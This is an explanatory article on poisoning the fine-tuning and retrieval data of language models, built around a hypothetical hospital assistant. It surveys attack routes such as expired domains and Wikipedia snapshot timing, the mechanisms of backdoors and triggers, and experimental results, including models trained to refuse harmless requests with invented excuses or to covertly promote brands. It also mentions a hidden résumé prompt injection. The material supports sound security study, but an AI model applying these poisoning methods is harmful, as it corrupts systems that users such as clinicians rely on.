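# Poisoning of fine-tuning data and domain-specific embedding data in language model development

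## What are fine-tuning and embedding data, and what does poisoning them mean?

Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with the data that a machine-learning model learns from or looks up, to change the model's behaviour. Most organisations adapt a general large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, rather than build one from nothing. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, or connect it to a store of specialist documents that software searches by meaning. The search relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts and are similar for texts with similar meanings. Someone who can alter the fine-tuning examples or the documents may be able to make the adapted model worse at its job, or make it produce content that serves the attacker.

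### From a general model to a hospital assistant

A hypothetical hospital wants an assistant that will answer its staff's questions about drugs and procedures, draft discharge letters, and decline to give a diagnosis in a doctor's place.

The hospital starts with a pre-trained model, which its developer has trained on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The model can continue almost any text, but the continuation may not be useful. If a nurse types a question about ibuprofen, the model may respond with four more questions about it instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the web.

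Instruction tuning deals with that problem by fine-tuning the model on pairs of an instruction and the desired response, such as a question about ibuprofen with a good answer, or a set of ward notes with a good discharge letter. Staff, contractors, volunteers and other language models write these pairs. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) examines 65 papers on these attacks and describes instruction tuning as a direct opening for an attacker, who can mix poisoned instructions with legitimate ones.

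The next stage is preference training. The hospital shows its nurses two drafts of the same letter and records which one they judge better, producing preference data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a second model to predict the nurses' verdicts, then trains the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Other methods train the assistant directly on the pairs. Either way, each record contains a prompt, two responses and a verdict, so an attacker may be able to poison the data just by reversing verdicts, without writing any text.

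The hospital then brings in its specialist data, which includes clinical guidelines, the list of approved drugs, old letters, and answers its pharmacists have written. It can train the model on this data, load the data into a searchable store, or do both. After deployment, the store keeps growing as departments add new guidelines. The hospital may also use staff corrections in the next round of fine-tuning, in which case part of the training data is in the running system.

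Real projects skip stages, repeat them or leave them to other organisations. The hospital might well download a checkpoint, a saved set of model weights, that another organisation has already tuned, and so inherit the effects of that organisation's data, including any tampering with it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "fine-tuning" for all the steps that update a pre-trained model's weights to adapt it. These include instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and methods that need less computing because they train only a small add-on set of weights, called an adapter.

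Developers usually fine-tune a model either to shape its behaviour or to add knowledge. Behaviour includes the tone of a letter, the layout of a drug chart and the requests that the assistant refuses. A modest number of consistent examples can have a large effect here, because the general model can already write politely and only needs training to do so consistently. To add knowledge, such as the hospital's own dosing rules, developers commonly train the model on a much larger amount of specialist text, using the same next-token training that produced the original model. The model doesn't store behaviour and facts in separate weights, so a question-and-answer pair that a pharmacist wrote to teach a polite tone also teaches whatever dose the answer contains.

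### What fine-tuning computes

Supervised fine-tuning, the method behind instruction tuning, adjusts the weights to minimise the negative log-probability of the desired responses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and $N$ is the number of training examples. In the $i$-th example, the instruction is $x_i$ and the desired response is $T_i$ tokens long. Token number $t$ of that response is $y_{i,t}$, and $y_{i,<t}$ is all the response tokens before it. The model gives the correct next token probability $p_\theta(\ldots)$, given the instruction and the response so far. Probabilities are at most 1, so their logarithms are zero or negative. The minus sign makes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ a positive penalty that shrinks as the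 desired response becomes more probable.

Suppose the desired response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. The whole response has a probability of 0.2, and its loss is $-\ln 0.2$, about 1.61. Training makes small changes to the weights to lower this loss. If the three probabilities rise to 0.9 each, the response has a probability of about 0.73 and the loss falls to about 0.32.

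Plain specialist text has no instruction, so $x_i$ is empty and every token of the document counts as part of the desired response. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

The formula has no term for whether a response is true or who wrote it. If an attacker adds a response with the wrong drug dose to the dataset as a desired response, training raises its probability with the same calculation it uses for a pharmacist's correct response.

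### Two meanings of "embedding"

The phrase "embedding domain knowledge" has two meanings. In the everyday sense, a developer embeds knowledge in a model by training it on specialist text, which stores the knowledge in the model's weights. In the technical sense, software converts documents into vectors, which are lists of numbers, so that it can look up the documents later.

To build the hospital's lookup, software would cut each guideline into passages. An embedding model, a neural network separate from the assistant, turns each passage into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers or more, and the hospital stores these vectors in a database. When a nurse asks a question, the same network turns it into a vector too. The retriever, the component that compares the vectors, finds the nearest passages, and the system adds them to the assistant's input along with the question. This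 method is called retrieval-augmented generation. A passage about stopping blood thinners before surgery can match a question about anticoagulants and operations, even though the two share almost no words.

This process never changes the assistant's weights, so if the hospital finds a false passage in its database, it can delete the passage and later queries will no longer retrieve it. A falsehood in the weights is not stored as a separate entry that can be deleted, and removing it may mean retraining the model on clean data. An attacker can also poison the embedding model's own training data, which often consists of pairs of questions and matching passages.

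Some of the most widely used guidance has the same ambiguity. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit organisation that publishes ranked lists of software security risks. In its 2023 list for language-model applications, the entry on training data poisoning, *LLM03*, defines embedding as turning words or phrases into vectors, which a developer can then use to train a language model. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* still lists embedding beside pre-training and fine-tuning as a stage that an attacker can target, but defines it only as "converting text into numerical vectors", without mentioning training. Another entry in the 2025 list, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, covers the vectors that retrieval-augmented generation uses to look up information, and includes data poisoning among the risks. A false guideline in the hospital's database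 would therefore fit under both 2025 entries.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition in August. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, it keeps the split between data and model poisoning in one category and vector and embedding weaknesses in another. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security-training company, summarises the poisoning category as covering pre-training, fine-tuning, the creation of embeddings, and retrieval.

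Specialists disagree about whether tampering with a document store counts as poisoning. Li and colleagues leave it out of their survey because retrieved text alters the output without updating the model's weights. OWASP's *3. Development-time threats* includes it because a document store, like training data, is used to control what the model does and so needs the same protection. The broad definition makes more sense for a nurse who reads a wrong dose on the screen, since the error is just as harmful whichever data was poisoned. The narrow definition is still a useful warning against comparing poisoning rates across the two kinds of data. Ten false passages in a database of a million are the same share of the data as ten false examples in a training set of a million, but they act through different mechanisms, so there is no reason to expect the same effect.

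### An attack on integrity

Security engineers classify attacks by the property they damage. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, which the OECD summarises as covering availability, integrity and privacy. An attack on privacy exposes information, and an attack on availability stops a system from working. An attack on integrity leaves the system running but makes its output untrustworthy. OWASP classes data poisoning as an integrity attack in both its 2023 and 2025 lists because tampered training data impairs the model's ability to make correct predictions. The boundary between integrity and availability attacks is not sharp, since the hospital has to switch off an assistant that gives enough bad answers.

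An attacker might scatter wrong answers through the training data to degrade the assistant's performance across the board. An attacker with something to sell might want targeted content, such as letters that recommend one company's painkiller. An attacker might also plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, which can be a word, phrase, topic or situation. A backdoored assistant could recommend a dangerous dose whenever a question contains the trigger and give sound advice otherwise.

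These categories overlap because an attacker chooses separately what the model produces and when it produces it. The painkiller advertisement could appear in every letter or only in letters about back pain. In the second case, it is targeted content behind a backdoor. The literature is inconsistent about what "targeted" means. In OWASP's guide to development-time threats, "targeted" poisoning causes bad behaviour only on specific inputs, and "sabotage" causes it on regular ones. Fendley and colleagues, following older work on image classifiers, call an attack targeted if it aims at one chosen output and untargeted if any wrong output will do.

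Triggers have also become more varied. Early attacks on language models used a fixed string of characters, which tends to look odd to a human reader. Later researchers used sentence structure, writing style or subject matter, and Li and colleagues suggest thinking of a trigger as a pattern of conditions rather than a particular string. An attacker who uses a rare string has to get it into the model's input. If the trigger is a topic, the attacker doesn't need to do anything more, because a user such as a nurse will set it off unknowingly by asking an ordinary question about that topic.

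OWASP uses the example of an autonomous missile's camera system to show why backdoors are hard to find. If an attacker adds pictures of houses labeled as fighter planes to the training data, a good set of test images would probably expose the fault. But if the attacker poisons only pictures of houses with a white cross on the door, the test set is unlikely to include such a house, so the system would probably pass. Inspecting the model offers little help, because it has no readable code containing the rule and people can't interpret its weights by looking at them.

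### What poisoning is not

Prompt injection is the attack that people most often confuse with poisoning. The attacker puts text into the model's input while the model is in use, causing it to depart from what its operator intended. In slides on the same US taxonomy, Vassilev classifies poisoning as a training-time attack and manipulating a model through instructions as an inference-time attack, meaning one that happens when the model is producing answers.

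Data poisoning and prompt injection can overlap in a document store. In one of OWASP's examples of data poisoning, a job applicant hides an instruction to recommend the candidate in a résumé, using white text on a white background. A recruiter's system stores the résumé and later retrieves it, and the model follows the instruction. The hidden text is therefore both poisoned data and a prompt injection. A résumé that listed a false degree would also poison the store, but without injecting an instruction. OWASP pointed out in 2023 that injected text can also end up in the training data if a developer trains on what users type.

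Accidental errors are harder to classify. A clerk at the hospital might load an outdated guideline, and the assistant would repeat the old dose just as it would repeat a forged one. OWASP is inconsistent on whether this is poisoning. Its 2025 entry on vectors and embeddings says that poisoning can be unintentional, while its guide to development-time threats treats accidental falsehoods as a real risk that falls outside security. Fine-tuning can do damage even when nothing in the data is wrong. Li and colleagues found in their own tests that entirely benign examples can weaken the safety training that leads a model to refuse harmful requests.

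Reserving the word "poisoning" for deliberate tampering is useful in practice because an attacker who knows about a spot check of the data can choose examples that pass it. Accidental mistakes aren't chosen to evade the check, so it will catch some of them.

Some researchers use "poisoning" only when the attacker supplies bad data and the victim does the training. Others include attackers who control the training procedure and hand over a finished, compromised model, which Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning. An attacker who controls training has far more power, so results from this setting are weak evidence of what someone with access to a few hundred examples could do.

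### Measuring an attack

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of relevant test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Fendley and colleagues define it as an average:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} F_j$$

There are $n$ test cases, and $F_j$ is 1 if the attack succeeds on case $j$ and 0 if it fails. (The notation here is a simplified version of theirs.)

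Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in the hospital's assistant to make it recommend a dangerous dose whenever the trigger is present. A tester writes 200 questions that contain the trigger, and the assistant recommends the dangerous dose in answer to 150 of them. The attack success rate is 150/200, or 75 per cent.

That figure is hard to interpret without comparisons. The tester should put the same 200 questions to an assistant trained without the poisoned data. If it recommends the dangerous dose 4 times, the baseline is 2 per cent and the poison accounts for nearly all of the effect. The tester should also ask the poisoned assistant 200 questions without the trigger, since a high rate there would mean that the bad behaviour is general and can be explained without a backdoor. The last measure is clean performance, the model's results on ordinary tasks. If the poisoned assistant scores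 81 per cent on a pharmacology test and the clean one scores 82, the hospital has little reason to suspect anything.

The definition of success can change the result considerably. For an untargeted attack, every wrong answer counts, so a clean model that gets 18 per cent of its answers wrong already has an "attack success rate" of 18 per cent. Some researchers let $F_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, such as a score for how insulting a reply is. If four replies score 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, averaging the scores gives a rate of 40 per cent, while counting every score above 0.5 as a success gives 50 per cent.

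The poisoning rate, the share of all training examples that are poisoned, describes the attacker's effort. If 50 of the hospital's 10,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, the rate is 0.5 per cent. Fendley and colleagues note that as the poisoning rate rises, the attack success rate generally rises too, often up to a point beyond which more poison adds little, and clean performance falls. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to use as few poisoned examples as will work. The rate alone doesn't show how much work the attack takes, because 0.5 per cent of 10,000 examples is 50, which an attacker could write in an afternoon, while 0.5 per cent of ten million is 50,000.

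## How does poisoned data get into a development pipeline?

An attacker may be able to write 50 poisoned examples in an afternoon, but they have no effect until a developer trains a model on them. According to Li and colleagues, researchers studying fine-tuning attacks most often assume that the attacker can already add samples to the training data. In practice, the attacker has to find a way to add them, and the options depend on where the developer gets its data.

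### Datasets that anyone can publish

Hugging Face is a website where developers share models and datasets. An attacker with an account there can upload a poisoned dataset and wait for someone to use it. They don't need to know who will download it, which model it will train or how the training works. But they can't choose the victim, so this is a poor way to attack a specific target, such as a particular hospital.

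Vechron's *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset and it stayed up for 6 months* is a first-person account of uploading 1,050 code samples, 50 of them with a backdoor, in October 2025. The writer reports that the dataset had 2,400 downloads by the time they told Hugging Face about it in April 2026. According to the writer, Hugging Face then removed it within 48 hours but had no way to warn the people who had downloaded it. The account is unconfirmed. Even if it is accurate, the writer doesn't know whether anyone trained a model on the data, since people download datasets for many other reasons.

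Attackers can also share poisoned checkpoints and adapters, which give the victim altered weights instead of altered data. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's computer.

### Web pages that change after a dataset links to them

An attacker may be able to poison a popular dataset by taking over web pages it already links to. Some large image datasets contain only a list of web addresses and captions, because distributing the images themselves would be expensive or raise copyright and privacy problems. Each developer who uses the list downloads the images afresh, so if an image has changed since the list was compiled, the developer trains on something the compilers never saw. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues,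 2023) calls this attack "split-view poisoning".

The attack works because people rent domain names and sometimes stop paying. Anyone can then buy the name and put new content at the old addresses. The attacker must control some of the addresses on the public list. They don't need to know when anyone will download the images, because every download after the purchase will include their content. They can't change the captions or add addresses.

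Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2023, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of the images in each dataset they studied by buying expired domains for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, a list of about 408 million captioned images, that is roughly 40,000 images. With $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05 per cent of LAION-400M and at least 0.61 per cent of FaceScrub, a much smaller list of celebrity photographs from 2014. Older lists tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired. But an attacker with $1,000 could have controlled 0.1 per cent of the images in another list, COYO-700M, on the day it was released in August 2022, because it had taken nearly a year to collect and some domains had already expired.

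The researchers then bought a few of the expired domains to find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets. Their server logged the requests and returned an error instead of an image. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also tested whether so few images could matter, using a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, about 0.00025 per cent of the total, and trained a model that matches pictures to text. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen picture in 60 per cent of cases. An attacker can therefore succeed without changing the captions, but this result comes from an image model and is weak evidence about chat models.

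These prices and shares are no longer current, and the defences have improved. Six of the datasets have since added cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. If the contents change at all, the code no longer matches, and a developer can discard the file. Carlini and colleagues also added this check to the most popular download tool. However, three datasets released after the first version of their paper had no such hashes.

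Checking hashes also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Website owners often resize or recompress images, and a cryptographic hash can't distinguish these changes from an attack. Developers therefore have a reason to leave the check off.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

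Datasets built from Wikipedia use periodic snapshots, which keep whatever was on each page when it was copied. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a page just before it is copied. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the edit stays in the snapshot if the page is copied before they undo it. The attacker therefore needs control of the page for only a short time and has to know roughly when the copying will happen, but doesn't need to know who will train on the snapshot.

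This route can reach fine-tuning data as well as pre-training data. WikiQA, a question-and-answer dataset, and WikiBio, a dataset for training models to write biographies, both draw on Wikipedia.

In 2022 the copying followed a published schedule and went through the articles in order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. They estimated the share of malicious edits that would end up in a snapshot with a calculation that simplifies to:

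$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,(1-r_i)$$

An attacker's edit to an article ends up in the copy only if it is made before the article is copied and no volunteer undoes it first. Suppose an attacker edits three articles. The first edit is too late, and the other two are in time but have a 50 and a 90 per cent chance of being undone before the copy. The expected share of edits that end up in the copy is (0 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 20 per cent. Editing earlier makes the attacker less likely to miss the copy but gives volunteers more time to undo the edit.

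The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia. Across other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, with a median of 8.2. The researchers made no edits and calculated these figures from Wikipedia's public history. Their timing assumptions were cautious, but the calculation leaves out the bans and rate limits that would stop anyone who tried to vandalise a large part of the encyclopedia. They thought shares this large were unlikely ever to occur. A campaign against a few dozen articles on one drug is more plausible and would need a far smaller share.

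They proposed copying the articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot's release so that volunteers' corrections could be applied to it. They estimated that volunteers undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so even a one-day delay would remove most of the malicious edits. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability.

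### Contractors, vendors and insiders

Much fine-tuning data never appears on the public web. A hospital might pay a data vendor for 5,000 questions and answers about drugs, and the vendor might pass the work to freelancers. A malicious freelancer needs to join the project and get their work past any reviewers. They don't need to see the model, the rest of the dataset or the training code, and they may not even need to know which hospital will use the answers. Someone who controls the vendor's systems could also alter other people's work after review.

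Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data, but that the feasibility of this is "less well studied" than that of poisoning web data. To judge the risk of web poisoning, Carlini and colleagues could look up the price of a domain and count the images on it. A similar study of contractors would have to measure how many examples one worker writes and how many bad ones reviewers catch, which would probably require a vendor's cooperation.

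OWASP sensibly advises developers to vet data vendors rigorously, but vetting a vendor may reveal little about a freelancer it hired recently.

An insider, such as a data engineer at the hospital, is in a stronger position because they already have permission to change the training files. They need no machine learning expertise to change a dose in a spreadsheet, and they may know which files nobody checks. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, distinguishes insiders with a grievance, who typically cause conspicuous damage, from those recruited by a state, a competitor or a criminal group to plant subtle faults. Hashes are little help against either kind if the insider changes the file before anyone computes its hash. The defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed rely on the dataset's maintainers being honest.

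### Users' conversations and ratings

A developer who trains on what users type gives every user some influence over the training data. An attacker can open one or more accounts and submit poisoned text through the product. They don't need to know how the system learns, but they have to guess which conversations the developer will keep.

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay was designed to learn the conversational style of 18- to 24-year-olds from its exchanges with users. A group of users fed it racist and inflammatory messages, and within 16 hours and about 96,000 tweets it was posting racist statements and Holocaust denial. Microsoft shut it down and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

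Attackers really did tamper with Tay's user input, but the case is less useful as a guide to modern fine-tuning. As Hershkovitz notes, Microsoft never disclosed the technical details of the vulnerability, so it is unclear how much of the output came from lasting changes to the model. Tay also learned from conversations as they happened, whereas a developer that collects conversations for later fine-tuning has time to filter them first.

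Users can also poison the data through ratings. If the hospital's assistant has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and the developer turns the clicks into preference data, an attacker can vote for bad answers. The attacker's clicks need to make up a noticeable part of the data, which could be much easier in a hospital where only 40 people ever press the buttons than in a product with millions of users.

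### Examples written by another model

Developers increasingly use one model to write training data for another. The hospital could ask a large, expensive model for 5,000 sample discharge letters and fine-tune a smaller, cheaper model on them. In this process, called distillation, the large model is the teacher and the small one is the student.

To poison the letters, an attacker has to influence the teacher model. They could tamper with its weights or training data, or plant text in the material it reads while writing. If the teacher is an agent that browses the web, a manipulated page can corrupt the record of its actions, and the student model is then trained on that record. The attacker doesn't need access to the student and may not know that it exists.

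This route is less predictable than writing the examples directly. A teacher with a backdoor will write normal letters unless the hospital's requests happen to contain the trigger. But a constant fault in the teacher could turn up in thousands of letters, and the hospital may check them less carefully if it trusts the teacher.

### What attackers have tampered with so far

Several incidents that people describe as data poisoning involved something else. A common example is PoisonGPT, an altered model that the security company Mithril Security put on Hugging Face in 2023 to demonstrate that it could spread false news. The company edited the model's weights directly and didn't poison any training data.

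It is unclear how well that technique works on newer models. Li and colleagues found that weight-editing attacks that worked on earlier models had less effect on modern open models. But Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could give a capable agent a hidden harmful behaviour. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could detect the edits.

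In other cases the attackers used ordinary malicious code, which works without a model learning anything. In May 2026 a repository on Hugging Face posed as an OpenAI model. The security company HiddenLayer found that the repository's instructions told users to run a file that started the attack. The malware stole information from Windows computers, and Heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* reports over 240,000 downloads.

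The break-in at Hugging Face two months later is easier to mistake for poisoning because it began with a malicious dataset. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the dataset exploited flaws in the company's processing software to run code on its servers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later revealed its own models were involved. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruders had altered any public models or datasets. If they had, this could have become one of the largest poisoning attacks on record, so the incident shows how a conventional break-in could lead to data poisoning.

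Some campaigns target the text that models take in. Hershkovitz's primer describes the Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of more than 180 fake news websites, and reports over 1,900 links to it across 44 language editions of Wikipedia. Hershkovitz concludes that the network has poisoned AI training data, on the evidence that chatbots gave no warning when asked about the network's content. This doesn't establish that training on the content changed any model, because a chatbot with web search can repeat a page it has just looked up.

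*Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) reports that organised posters on Reddit got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This was most likely tampering with looked-up text rather than training data, because a search summary relies on pages it retrieves. Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, targets training data. It asks website owners to feed faulty code to the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) notes that it is unclear how many owners will take part or how easily the companies can filter the code out.

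None of these is a confirmed attack on a fine-tuning dataset. There appear to be no such attacks on the public record for 2025 and 2026, and the Vechron account is the closest candidate. Hershkovitz mentions "several recent poisoning incidents" involving model repositories, but names none of them there and mostly cites academic studies. Two of the primer's four "real-world" case studies are research demonstrations. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* reports that the security company found no figure for how often poisoning happens in any analyst report or survey it checked.

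The lack of cases is only weak evidence of safety. A victim may never notice a good backdoor, and a company that does may keep quiet. But attackers may also have had little reason to bother. The people behind the fake OpenAI repository could steal passwords as soon as someone ran their file, while a poisoned dataset helps the attacker only if someone trains on it, deploys the model and then triggers the behaviour. Carlini (2023), in *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, a talk about the same research, counted about 6,000 papers on attacking machine-learning systems and "almost no 'real' attacks". For fine-tuning data, the evidence of a threat still comes almost entirely from laboratory experiments in which the researchers poisoned the dataset themselves.

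## How do a few poisoned examples change what a fine-tuned model says?

A fine-tuned model often learns the behaviour an attacker wants from a very small share of its training data, because most of the clean examples are about something else.

### Why clean data may not cancel the poison

Suppose an attacker wants the hospital's assistant to recommend one company's painkiller in discharge letters. The fine-tuning data contains 1,000 clean examples of other tasks, such as answering questions about procedures. The attacker adds ten discharge letters that all recommend the company's painkiller.

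A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Training changes the weights so that the correct token's score rises, and the size of the change depends on how improbable the model thought that token was. For a single token, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1$$

where $z_y$ is the correct token's score and $p_y$ is its probability. If the model already gives an ordinary word a probability of 0.9, the slope is −0.1 and training raises the score slightly. If it gives the brand name a probability of 0.001, the slope is −0.999, about ten times as steep. Each poisoned letter therefore has its strongest effect at the token that matters most to the attacker.

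The ten letters also change the weights in similar directions, so their effects add up. Accidental errors are usually less consistent. If ten clerks each entered a different wrong drug, the effects of their errors would partly cancel.

Clean letters can counteract the poison. When a clean letter names another drug in the same place, training lowers the brand's score in proportion to the brand's current probability, so the effect is tiny at first and grows as the brand becomes more likely. The clean and poisoned letters balance when the brand's probability equals its share of the examples that the model can't tell apart. If the data contained 990 clean letters that matched the ten poisoned ones up to the point where the drug is named, the brand would settle at about 1 per cent. If the poisoned letters are the only letters in the data, the probability can rise towards 100 per cent, even though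 they still make up only about 1 per cent of the dataset.

An attacker can use a trigger to get the same effect in a dataset full of clean letters. If an unusual phrase appears only in the instructions for the ten poisoned letters, the model can fit all the data by recommending the brand when the phrase is present and other drugs when it is absent. No clean example contradicts that rule, so the model learns to follow it.

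In real training, tasks share weights, so a behaviour can spread from one to another, and training may stop long before the effects balance. Test questions also differ from the training examples, so only an experiment can show how far the behaviour spreads.

### Early demonstrations

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, taught models to treat a film character's name as a sign of praise. They trained the models on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets for classifying sentiment or toxicity. They mixed in 100 poisoned examples, mostly hostile texts that contained the name and had a favourable label. On thirteen tasks not used in training, a model with 3 billion parameters misjudged 92.8 per cent of negative texts containing the name. When every poisoned example had a correct label, the figure was still 55.6 per cent. Accuracy on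 ordinary texts didn't suffer.

The researchers chose their examples by analysing a simpler classifier that adds up one weight per phrase. A training example changes a phrase's weight most when the phrase occurs often and the classifier is badly wrong about the text, for the same reason that an improbable token has a steep slope. On toxicity tasks, the error rate was 70.7 per cent with poisoned examples chosen this way and 37.7 per cent with poisoned examples picked at random. The random examples worked better on sentiment tasks, so the simple classifier is only a rough guide to how a language model responds to poisoning.

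The model learned the poisoned behaviour more slowly than its ordinary task. After two epochs, or passes through the training data, accuracy on ordinary examples was already within 4.5 points of its level after ten epochs, but the attack succeeded on only 21.4 per cent of test cases. After ten epochs, the attack succeeded on 92.8 per cent.

Wan and colleagues also tried to make the name disrupt any task. With 756 poisoned examples concentrated in two training tasks, the name lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. Spreading the same number of examples over 36 tasks lowered scores by at least 42.9 points in every run. When only two tasks are poisoned, the model can associate the fault with those tasks, but the main thing that poisoned examples from 36 tasks have in common is the name.

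These attacks caused obvious errors, but Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, wanted changes that a user might overlook. They had another language model write answers that mentioned a fast-food brand, and used them to replace between 1 and 10 per cent of a 52,000-example dataset. The fine-tuned models mentioned the brand more often as the share of poisoned examples grew, including in answers to human-written instructions from a different dataset. Inserting a stock phrase about the brand into answers by hand had less effect.

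In a second attack, Shu and colleagues trained models to refuse harmless requests and give a plausible excuse. One model declined to name the largest US state, saying it had no access to real-time information. It had not seen that question in training, so it had learned to make up excuses for new questions. The researchers report that text quality barely changed, but they measured fluency and relevance, and a fluent refusal to explain how aeroplanes fly does not help the user.

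Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, made a model behave as if a hidden instruction were attached to every question on a chosen topic. They had a model answer questions about Joe Biden while following an instruction to be subtly negative, then deleted the instruction and kept the questions and answers. Including 52 of these pairs in the training data, 0.1 per cent of the total, raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0 to 40 per cent. The effect levelled off at 44.5 per cent with 520 pairs, probably because some of the test questions asked for plain facts or for Biden's achievements.

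Comparisons in the same experiment support the account of how a behaviour becomes tied to a topic. Adding honest answers about Biden to the training data left the share of negative answers at 0.5 per cent, so extra training on the subject did not cause the negativity. When the researchers applied the negative instruction to training questions on random subjects, only 10.5 per cent of the model's answers about Biden were negative. Telling an unpoisoned model to be negative made 11 per cent of its answers negative, so training on examples steered this model far more effectively than instructing it.

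The share of negative answers rose from 6 to 72 per cent for OpenAI but only from 10 to 32 per cent for abortion. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model is harder to shift on a subject its original training covered at length. They also taught the model to insert a harmless line of code into Python programs. The line appeared in 39.6 per cent of answers to Python problems and 3 per cent of answers about another language, Java.

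### Ten poisoned examples among a thousand

These studies used different models, tasks and measures of success, so their numbers are hard to compare. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) ran one attack on twelve open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and systematically varied its design. Each training set had 10 poisoned examples of a target task and 1,000 clean examples, 50 from each of 20 other tasks. The attack used no trigger phrase and was meant to make the model mention the attacker's chosen content whenever it did the target task.

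The main target task was writing a poem from a title. The attacker wanted the poem to mention a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. Some versions of the attack targeted one particular word, such as the name of one country, and others targeted any member of a category, such as any Central American country. The poisoned responses mentioned the content either once or five times. These options give 16 versions of the attack. The table shows each model's results with responses of about 500 words. The benchmark column gives the average change in score, up or down, on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, for one of the strongest versions.

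| Model | Best attack success (%) | Mean attack success (%) | Benchmark change (points) | Mean spillover (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 91.5 | 46.5 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-2-32B | 91.0 | 47.6 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Qwen-2-14B | 90.5 | 52.2 | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 43.8 | 0.8 | 1.38 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 84.9 | 33.7 | 1.3 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81.5 | 41.6 | 0.9 | 0.46 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 80.7 | 37.1 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
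| Yi-1.5-9B | 77.5 | 32.7 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-2-3B | 73.7 | 30.1 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 72.9 | 38.4 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.8 | 35.8 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.1 | 25.9 | 2.0 | 1.33 |

The average success rate was 38.8 per cent, and the best version exceeded 70 per cent on eleven of the twelve models. Spillover, the appearance of the attacker's content on other tasks, averaged 0.47 per cent, but it was above 1.3 per cent for two models and reached 6.6 per cent in the worst case. A developer would not have noticed the attack from the benchmark scores, because nearly half of them went up and the largest change, 3.4 points, was an improvement.

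Some poems would mention birds or a year even without poisoning, so a few of the successes may be coincidences. There can't be many, at least for Qwen-2-7B, because the model produced the content only 2.1 per cent of the time when it was trained on the same poisoned data with a different method.

The attack's design mattered more than the model's size, although researchers disagree about the effect of size in general. Mentioning the content five times in each poisoned response, rather than once, roughly doubled the success rate, from 26.0 to 57.7 per cent for a particular word and from 21.1 to 50.4 per cent for a category. Each mention is another place where training raises the content's score.

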